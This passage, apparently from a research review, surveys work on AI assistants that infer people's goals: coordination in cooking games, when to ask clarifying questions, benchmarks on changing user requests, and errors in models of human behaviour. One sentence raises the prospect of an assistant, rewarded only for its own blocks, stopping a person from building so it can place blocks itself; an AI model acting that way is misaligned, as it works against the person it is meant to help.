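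Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, and small models made by compressing larger ones often lost the most. Some failures happened because the two copies used different conventions. In one conversation, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first.

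The results also depended on which model sent the first message. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini covered an average of 77 percent of the route when o3 opened the conversation, and 62 percent when GPT-4.1 mini did. A single opening message from o3 made two weaker models much more successful, because it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares. o3 helped less when it joined later, and it tended to copy the style the weaker models had already adopted.

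These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed. The experiment still shows that a model can be good at a task without being good at sharing it, even with an identical partner. It doesn't test whether a model can infer its partner's goal, because both models knew they had to reach the end of the maze.

### When the partner wants a different soup

Most of the evidence for the fourth view is limited to partners who differ in style and skill but all pursue one goal, which the agent has practised for. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a "known and fixed reward function" and does not produce agents that can infer preferences in general. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard kitchens have only one recipe, so the only uncertainty about a partner is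 where they will go. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) argues that an agent in a human environment should not assume that everyone it meets shares its goal.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows that fictitious co-play can fail when a partner has a preference that no agent in the training pool had. In the paper's kitchen task, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every agent in the pool therefore learned to make onion soup, and so did the final agent trained with them. When its partner kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the final agent added onions, which made a worthless mixture, and the pair scored 15.6.

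They fixed this by giving some training partners secret preferences. Each of these partners had its own random reward or penalty for each of a list of events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. After training, they kept the partners that behaved most differently from one another and combined them with an equal number of ordinary partners. An agent that practised with this pool scored 277.9 with the tomato-lover. When playing with real people, it was also the only one of four agents that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained tomatoes.

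So practice can teach an agent to follow a preference that nobody tells it about, as long as the pool includes partners with preferences of that kind. But somebody has to list the events those preferences can depend on, and a preference that depends on something else may never appear in the pool. The final agent also earns the game's reward, not its partner's. It learns to help with tomato soup because tomato soup scores points. If its partner keeps covering the counters with dishes, it learns to get soup out despite the dishes, which may not be what that partner wants.

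A kitchen task by Gessler and colleagues comes closer to a hidden-goal problem. Only one cook can see which recipe will earn points, and the other has to infer it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the same kitchen and describes the main clues as the ingredients that the partner carries and puts in the pot. In the simpler version, self-play agents scored 172 with the partners they had trained with and 36 with new partners. Agents that had trained from varied starting positions scored 112 with new partners, and agents from fictitious co-play scored 1.

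That is a poor result for fictitious co-play, the fourth view's best-known method, although Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners and think a larger one could help. The method did better in another of their kitchens, where the cook who knows the recipe can press a button to show it to the other cook, for a small penalty. It scored 46 with new partners there, the best of the four methods tested, but self-play partners who had trained together scored 154.

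## Fifth view: let the person say what they want

In that last kitchen, one cook could settle which recipe to make by pressing a button. Most people can do the same by speaking. Someone who says "I'm making a parfait" conveys in four words what an assistant might otherwise need many actions to infer.

Speech is also a quick way to correct a mistake. In the earlier example of a switch from salad to parfait, the assistant judged salad 64 times as likely as parfait after the first three actions. Suppose the person then says "Actually, I'd like a parfait", and someone who wants a parfait is 1,000 times as likely to say this as someone who wants salad. The odds become 1,000 to 64 in favour of parfait, and the probability the assistant gives it rises from under 2 percent to 94 percent.

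In the fifth view, the assistant relies on what people say and asks when they haven't said enough. But people leave things out and change their requests, and every question takes up their time.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the right help would save a person 10 minutes, the wrong help would cost them 4, and a question would cost them 1. If the assistant's best guess has probability p of being right, acting on it saves an average of

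10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4 minutes

If the person gives a clear answer, asking first saves 10 − 1 = 9 minutes. Asking is therefore better when 9 is greater than 14p − 4, which is true until the assistant is about 93 percent sure (p = 13/14). More generally, the assistant should ask when

cost of the question < (1 − p) × (gain from right help + loss from wrong help)

The factor 1 − p is there because the answer makes a difference only when the guess would have been wrong.

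The threshold depends on the situation. If wrong help would waste 50 minutes, perhaps because the assistant deleted the wrong files, it should ask until it is about 98 percent sure. If the person is concentrating and an interruption would set them back 5 minutes, the threshold drops to 64 percent. If the person gives a usable answer only half the time, the threshold is 86 percent.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for AI agents that work alone on long tasks. It says that questions break the person's concentration, hold up the work until the person replies, and reduce trust when there are too many.

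### Reading an instruction in context

An assistant doesn't always need to ask about an unclear instruction. If someone puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", they almost certainly want three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* introduced CLIPS, a method that uses a person's words and actions together as evidence about their goal.

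CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both partners. The person carries out their own part and mentions a few of the planned steps aloud. For each possible goal, a planner works out what such a plan would look like, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe its steps in the words they used. The update is then, in simplified form,

new belief in a goal ∝ old belief × P(actions given the goal) × P(words given the goal)

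Suppose the person wants either a yellow gem or a blue one, and the assistant thinks they are equally likely. The person's steps are twice as likely if they want the yellow gem as if they want the blue one, and their request for "the red key" is five times as likely. The steps alone would raise the probability of yellow to 67 percent, and the words alone would raise it to 83 percent. Together they make yellow ten times as likely as blue, a probability of 91 percent.

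The assistant has to leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. If it assumed that its standing still was part of the person's plan, it might conclude that the person had a goal they needed no help with.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 household problems. They compared it with assistants that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that chose something matching the instruction without considering the goal.

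| Assistant | Share of the right help it chose, gems | Length of the joint plan, gems | Share of the right help it chose, household | Length of the joint plan, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 83% | 1.26 | 96% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 40% | 1.68 | 84% | 1.30 |
| Literal | 54% | 1.55 | 70% | 1.48 |

In one puzzle, the person asked for a red key but needed two to reach the gem. CLIPS fetched both, while the literal assistant fetched only one. In another, the person asked for a red door to be opened. There were two, and CLIPS chose the one that led to both gems the person might have wanted. A hundred people who judged the gem puzzles chose 85 percent of the right help on average, slightly less than CLIPS.

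The researchers wrote the problems to contain this kind of ambiguity, which favours a method designed to resolve it. Each problem also had at most 12 possible goals, and CLIPS checked every one. Like Fern and colleagues' assistant, CLIPS assigns no value to information, and the researchers name clarifying questions as a next step.

### Do language models ask?

Language models seldom ask questions before answering unless someone encourages them to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected real requests to a commercial assistant that contained everything needed for a good answer, then removed some of the information. A request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications might become "Help me work on this article". Given the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question before answering 10.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.4 percent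 of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent.

The test counts every direct answer to a vague request as a mistake, which is too strict if we follow the rule above. In a chat, a wrong answer may waste only a few seconds of the user's time, and a rough draft can be a good way to find out what they want. Guessing is harder to defend when an agent works alone with access to someone's files.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind on 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. They made the goal, the background information or the restrictions ambiguous or missing. They paired five models (two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. When the task was unclear, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with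 three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent with the fourth, averaged over the models. How often an agent asks therefore depends heavily on the harness.

Agents completed a task and kept to its restrictions in 76.5 percent of runs with full instructions, but in only 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. When the restrictions were missing, agents completed as many tasks as with full instructions, but broke at least one restriction in each completed task. The test's design partly explains this result, since nobody had told the agents about those restrictions. But the result also shows a limit of asking, because a request with a missing restriction may look complete, while an agent can easily notice that it has no goal.

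Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of fully answering the agents' questions by substituting the results of runs with complete instructions. The agents never received actual answers. By this estimate, the success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when restrictions were missing.

In *LHAW*, by contrast, agents could use a tool to ask a simulated user questions, and the user answered. Asking rates ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash on software repairs to 97 percent for GPT-5.2 on tasks that required it to choose and combine tools. When they could ask, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more of the unclear tool tasks, although GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude.

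Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive a question would seem. When they told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score rose by 25.6 points compared with not being able to ask. When they said that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a real failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added only 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the other 124. The model adjusted sensibly to the user's availability, but someone had to tell it how available the user was.

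### Training over several turns

Models may answer so readily because of how developers train them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, point out that standard methods mostly reward the next reply. A clarifying question looks like a poor reply if the score ignores the rest of the conversation. Their method scores each reply by simulating what might follow, with another language model as the user:

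reward for a reply = average over simulated conversations of (task success − length penalty + rating of the interaction)

They used this reward to train a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent. The shorter time matters because questions take time too. But the model had also learned to offer suggestions, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from asking questions.

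Telling a model to ask more clarifying questions is easier than training it to, but the model then also asks them when a request is already complete. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, its asking rate rose from 2.0 to 47.2 percent on the vaguest requests and from 1.6 to 42.8 percent on complete ones. After training over several turns, the model asked questions on 91.2 percent of the vaguest requests and 5.2 percent of the complete ones.

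For this training, a stronger model that could see the missing details proposed several questions at each point in a conversation. The researchers scored each question by how many details it immediately brought out and how well the conversation could go from there, then trained Qwen to favour the better questions. Its final answers matched the user's full request much more closely, and on the vaguest requests the score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 out of 1. The training carried over only partly to a different set of ambiguous questions, where Qwen asked for clarification 16.3 percent of the time, up from 1.1 percent.

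Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question in a way that comes close to measuring its value:

reward for a question = log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

A separate model, which does not change during training, supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero. A second reward teaches the model when to ask, based on whether the request really was ambiguous.

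Training models to copy example conversations has had mixed results. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), copying lowered a Qwen model's writing score from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.65. Zhang, Bao and colleagues had more success with copying, perhaps because they selected the highest-scoring conversations. Their copying model asked questions about 85.6 percent of the vaguest requests. In *SpeakRL* (2025), rewarding a model only for the quality of its questions led it to complete more tasks in shorter conversations.

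A model can learn when to ask and still make poor use of the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), trained models chose correctly between asking and answering in about 94 percent of cases, but gave the right final answer in only 34 to 39 percent. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models and found that they had trouble with contradictory replies and did worse as conversations grew longer.

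### When the person revises the request

A person who can tell the assistant what they want can also tell it when that changes. Someone might ask for a Java program that prints its intermediate steps, then switch to Python, then say that it needn't print anything. The assistant has to drop the Java and printing requirements and keep the rest. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for failures in which replaced or withdrawn instructions still affect the result.

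Their test, IntentFlux, starts with tasks that have an established way of marking the answer, including programming, maths, database queries and summaries. It spreads each task over a conversation in which a simulated user makes three kinds of edit:

- adding a requirement;
- deleting a requirement;
- replacing one requirement with another.

The final request is always the original task, so the original marking still applies. The researchers kept a false requirement, which the user later withdraws, only if obeying it would change the mark. For each requirement, the conversation could include up to one discarded alternative at the easy level, three at the medium level and five at the hard level. It could also include up to the same number of withdrawn requirements. The user never summed up the final request.

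These are the shares of 125 tasks on which each model earned full marks:

| Model | Whole task in one message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
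| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

On average, the share fell from 0.60 to 0.22 at the hard level. The figures for a single message look low because a third of the tasks were summaries or descriptions, which very rarely get full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on those tasks, so its single-message figure of 0.632 was close to its practical maximum of 0.664.

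The harder conversations were also longer, and length alone could have confused the models. To test this, Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, followed by messages saying that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as those in which the request changed. The model's average score, counting partial marks, was 0.734 when the request stayed the same, 0.469 when it changed, and 0.778 when the model received the task in one message. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, although in maths the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation.

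This comparison doesn't show that revisions caused the rest of the loss, because the unrevised conversation gave every requirement at the start, whereas the revised ones introduced them gradually, which can itself hurt performance. The models often left out deleted items, as they should, so they didn't always keep following old instructions. In tasks that called for a software function, a common error was to put a new value in the wrong place.

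*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* separates these kinds of change. It tested nine models: GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Mistral Large 3. In the main test, the user revealed two details late, revised two and switched to a related task twice. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99 to 80.5 percent in maths and from 86 to 80 percent in software repair. Its results for each kind of change alone were:

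| Type of change, made twice | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |

Two simple revisions did little damage. In web search, details given late did the most damage. The much larger losses in IntentFlux may therefore come from combining gradual disclosure with many edits. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used different tasks and mostly different models.

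### Keeping track of the current request

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a second model that keeps a list of the requirements still in force. After each message, the second model removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. The main model receives the list just before the latest message. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score on medium conversations from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing methods of condensing a long conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old and new versions of a requirement.

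The improvement may not have come from the list itself. In a separate run with the same computing budget, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and the full method scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error.

Even when the researchers supplied a correct list of the final requirements, the score rose only to 0.549, well below the 0.778 for a single message. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 on database queries. After task switches, a correct recap at every turn raised its accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single message. The models therefore have trouble both working out the current request and acting on it while the old conversation is still in their context. On these figures, a user whose request has changed several times would do best to start a new conversation and state the whole request again.

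Restating the request within the same conversation can help too. In a test where Qwen3.5-122B used tools to handle deliveries and travel bookings, its average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the request changed partway through. When the user restated the final request at the end, the model scored 0.720.

### Changes that the user doesn't announce

So far, the user has always announced the change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a test in which the simulated user may change their mind silently and reveal it only if the agent asks. Each question uses up some of the user's limited patience, and when too little is left, the agent has to act on what it knows.

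With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, a simple method of asking raised success from 52.5 to 54.8 percent in online shopping, and from 49.9 to 67.6 percent in customer service for a shop, where the agent changes real orders in a database. Zhang, Chao and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the more serious consequences of a misunderstanding, which fits the rule for when to ask. One more elaborate method scored 45.6 percent in online shopping, worse than not asking. Asking helped most after a silent change, raising success in the shop's customer service from 33.3 to 56.1 percent.

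The researchers also examined 16,596 conversations with a deployed agent. In 23.7 percent of them, two judges agreed that there was some mismatch between what the user said and what the user wanted.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested how customer-service agents handled changes of goal that the user usually announced, such as moving from a list of transactions to a disputed charge. An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the user over to a human. On airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent. But Claude scored higher than GPT-4o, 69.9 to 59.5 percent, on a broader measure of how well they did the task. These models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the difference between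 acknowledging a change and carrying it out is more likely to last.

### People who cannot say what they want

This view relies on people saying what they want, which can be hard. A cook may be talking to someone else or have a noisy blender running, and some of the people who most need help find it hard to speak or type. Others can speak but have only a vague idea of their needs, as Wu and colleagues note, or misjudge their preferences, as in the email study described earlier. People also overestimate how much an assistant already knows, as Zhang, Bao and colleagues point out, so they may not realise they have left something out.

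One reply is that people don't have to describe the whole goal. They can react to a draft, choose between two suggestions or answer a narrow question about the next step. The assistant in *CollabLLM* worked partly in this way, asking about the tone of an article and suggesting that the writer add an anecdote. This works well for someone who will recognise what they want when they see it, but it helps less when there is a restriction that neither side thinks to mention.

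There is also little evidence yet on people who work out what they want during the conversation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues simulate a user who has fixed preferences and readily reveals them when asked the right question. They acknowledge that a shopper's preferences may emerge or change during the conversation, and that the gains they report are probably an upper limit.

CLIPS offers another way to help someone who cannot speak at that moment, because it uses words if there are any and otherwise relies on actions. The assistant chose 84 percent of the right help from actions alone in the household problems, but only 40 percent in the gem puzzles. Without words, it also has to notice a change of goal from actions, and it again depends on its model of how people behave.

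## How good must the assistant's model of people be?

Every method so far needs some account of how people act. It may be a formula, a network trained on recordings, or the habits of the partners an agent practised with. Researchers disagree about how closely this account has to match real people. Some think an assistant needs data on what people actually do. Others assume that people are roughly rational, an assumption that requires few or no recordings and carries over easily to new tasks. A third group trains with varied artificial partners and hopes that their range of behaviour covers that of real people.

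### Partners who make mistakes

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, made an early case for using human data. They begin by explaining that expecting perfect play is safe with an opponent but risky with a partner. In the competitive version of one example, an agent expects 3 points against an opponent who plays perfectly, and gets 7 when the opponent slips. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner also making the best move, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

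To test this, they built the simplified Overcooked that later studies adopted, and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a network to imitate human play, then trained an agent to score well with this imitation as its partner. They trained a second imitation on the other half and used it as the test partner.

Agents that had practised only with themselves or with other agents did very well together, but with the test partner they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The agent that had practised with the imitated human did much better. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitated human scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

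The advantage was smaller with real people, probably because they learned to adapt to their partner's habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

In these results, human data worked better than assuming a perfect partner, but they don't show that it helped because it came from people. An imitation network also plays more erratically than a trained agent, so its partner practises in more kinds of situation, and that variety may be what helped. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent in many kitchens. Later work, described under the fourth view, has made it more plausible. Gessler and colleagues recovered most of the lost score by varying the starting positions, and Jha and colleagues trained agents that played well with people by varying the kitchen. Neither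 group used human data.

Carroll and colleagues also tried an agent that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when it had an exact copy of the test partner's policy, but it got stuck in loops when it used the imitation trained on the other half of the recordings. The same kind of human model was therefore good enough for training an agent but not for planning.

### Recordings or a varied pool

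Strouse and colleagues later found that fictitious co-play, which uses no human data, did better with people than training with an imitation of human players. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches again with 80 people, in a more complicated kitchen where players could make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. This time, the agent trained with imitated humans scored higher than agents trained with any of three pools of artificial partners. One of the pools had no partners that used tomatoes, so the agent trained with it never learned to use them. Yu and colleagues had seen the same weakness in fictitious co-play.

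Liang and colleagues then combined the two sources. Their network condenses each recorded game into a short list of numbers describing how a player behaves, and can turn any such list back into a partner. New lists produce new partners, including blends of old ones. In the combined version, they trained the network on games between artificial agents, adjusted it with a few dozen human games, and generated practice partners from lists near the average for the human games.

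An agent trained this way did best in both kitchens that people played in, beating the best earlier method by 60 percent in one and 43 percent in the other. When the network learned from human games alone, it improved on plain imitation in only one of the two. The results therefore support using human data to choose which artificial partners to practise with. They also suggest that a little human data can be enough, at least for a one-minute cooking game.

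### Rational people with habits

The usual noisily rational model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each earlier choice of A as a separate random mistake.

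They instead apply the formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A person is still more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but keeps whichever policy they have. In a simplified version with two types of people, 30 percent usually take A, 70 percent usually take B, and everyone follows their habit 90 percent of the time. Before seeing a person walk, we would predict A with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. After four days of A, we can be almost certain this person is in the first group, so the prediction rises to about 0.9, while the usual model would stay at 0.34.

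Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens. The usual model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate human players, even though the new model had trained on no human games and could learn about each player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

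This is good evidence that a rationality assumption can work without human training data, if it allows for habits. But Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the players' goals. An assistant that doesn't know the goal has a harder problem, since someone who takes the longer route every day may do so out of habit or to stop at a shop. They also trained an assistant with the model as its practice partner. The assistant did better than one trained with the usual model and almost as well as one trained with human data, but its test partner was an imitation network, not a real person. Giving the assistant a memory, so that it could adapt to each partner's habits, made little difference.

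### What a small error can do

An assistant that infers goals can make mistakes that more evidence doesn't fix. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An assistant that assumes ordinary noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. If the assistant knew what kind of irrationality to expect, it sometimes learned more than it would have from a rational person.

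Some mistakes are worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines assistants that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because they couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one, an assistant that doesn't realise this may conclude that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options the assistant thinks they had, so the assistant infers the opposite of what they want. The paper suggests that designers who can't avoid errors should lean toward the less harmful kinds.

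In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model is good enough. They first prove that it can fail in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is extremely close to the assistant's model, but whose reward the assistant gets badly wrong. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the assistant saw. They consider it unlikely that a model's errors would fall on those same actions in practice.

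Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the human model

The human model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c is larger when action probabilities distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.1, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.4. Halving the model's error lowers that limit to 0.2.

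The result requires behaviour to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but most of their experiments fit the pattern. In one, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. An assistant then inferred the landing site from an imitation of these players. Its guesses steadily improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play toward real human play.

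Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less hopeful. They object to measuring the error as the distance between two sets of numbers. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged but can produce a large distance. A reward of 0.01 for salad is very close to a reward of −0.01, but the two describe opposite preferences. They instead use a measure from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

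They prove that, by this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. Suppose the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.9. A bonus of 900 now and a penalty of 1,000 at the next step then cancel out, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The assistant could include this pair in the inferred reward without changing any of its predictions. But if the true factor is 0.91, the pair is worth −10, which may outweigh everything the person cares about, and multiplying both amounts by a thousand would make it −10,000.

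They also show that getting β wrong doesn't cause this kind of harm. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling all the rewards, so a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. This is consistent with the earlier warning about overestimating β, because Skalse and Abate assume that the assistant has seen the person's whole policy. An assistant that has seen only a few actions may become too confident too soon.

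Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the average error for well-behaved models when only one reward fits the evidence best, while Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every possible reward. Skalse and Abate's result is much less worrying for an assistant choosing among 30 dishes, which never considers a bonus of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000, than for one that has to learn everything a person values. They agree that a restricted set of rewards may avoid the problem, as long as it still includes the true one.

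Neither result justifies judging a model of people only by how well it predicts them. Hong and colleagues found an upper limit on the error in inferring goals. This limit falls as predictions improve, but the actual error can still rise while staying below it. Milli and Dragan found such a case, in which a model that predicted people's moves better was worse at inferring their goals.

### Building from a plan the assistant can't see

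These theorems concern the inferred reward, not how useful the help is. Laidlaw and colleagues tested usefulness more directly with AssistanceZero, the method behind the Minecraft assistant in the opening section, which helps build a house without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. Every correct placement or removal scores +1 for the pair, and every incorrect one scores −1. People built the houses in an earlier study, and the researchers kept the test houses out of training.

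The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. The assistant built almost nothing. Most of its early placements were wrong, so it mainly learned to stop placing blocks. Later successes were hard to notice because the shared reward also depended on what the person did, and because even a sensible guess about a hidden plan is sometimes wrong.

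The assistant's share of the house rose to 7 percent when it was rewarded only for its own blocks and given a separate training signal for the right kind of block. But rewarding it only for its own blocks changes its goal, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of each move, but here that depends on the hidden plan and on the person. The new network therefore has four outputs, called heads, all based on the game so far:

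- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come;
- the goal head gives, for every location, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house;
- the human action head gives a probability for each move the person might make next.

The goal head serves as the belief in the first view. It makes a separate prediction for each location, so the assistant never has to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

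Before each move, the assistant uses the heads to imagine how the game might continue:

1. It picks one of its own actions to try, as described below.
2. It draws a reply by the person from the human action head.
3. It updates the imagined world and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. If a location should hold stone with a probability of 0.8 and be empty with a probability of 0.2, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
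4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, and uses the value head to estimate the rest.
5. It adds the result to the record of every action along the way, then starts again from the real situation.

In step 1, the assistant tries the action with the highest

average result so far + k × policy probability × √(tries of all actions) ÷ (1 + tries of this action)

The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours actions to which the policy head gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The value of k sets the balance between them. After 100 of these imagined games, the assistant chooses its real move, favouring the actions it tried most often.

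Training adjusts the policy head to match the search's choices. The other heads learn from what happened in the simulated game, including the true plan and the person's moves. After this training, the assistant built 27 percent of the house with the same simulated builder, and the builder's actions fell from 200 to 158. The trained assistant did just as well using the policy head without the search, so the search was useful mainly during training.

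### Eight models of a builder

The simulated builder also has to resemble a person, because the assistant learns to help whatever builder it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates noisy rationality. Three learned to imitate five people, who were recorded building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One of these models learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three models each combined one of the imitation models with planning.

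The combined models use piKL, which searches for rewarding moves but starts from those the imitation model rates as likely. If the imitation model predicts that a person would now work on a wall, the search mostly covers ways of doing that and favours those that make progress.

The table compares four of the models with real people building alone. Cross entropy is the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual move, so lower is better.

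| Model of the builder | Cross entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's move a probability of about 14 percent. The AlphaZero model typically gave it about 0.1 percent. The reward-driven models build far too fast and in ways that people don't. An imitation model predicts single moves best, but its small errors add up, so it finishes too little of the house. Adding planning to imitation brings the pace close to that of real people and makes the predictions only slightly less accurate.

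Part of this match comes from tuning. The researchers could adjust how closely the planner followed the imitation model, and they chose a setting that gave a human pace. The planner finished 60 percent of the house in five minutes with a looser setting and 36 percent with a tighter one. Even so, with the tighter setting it predicted people about as well as the imitation model alone and built much faster.

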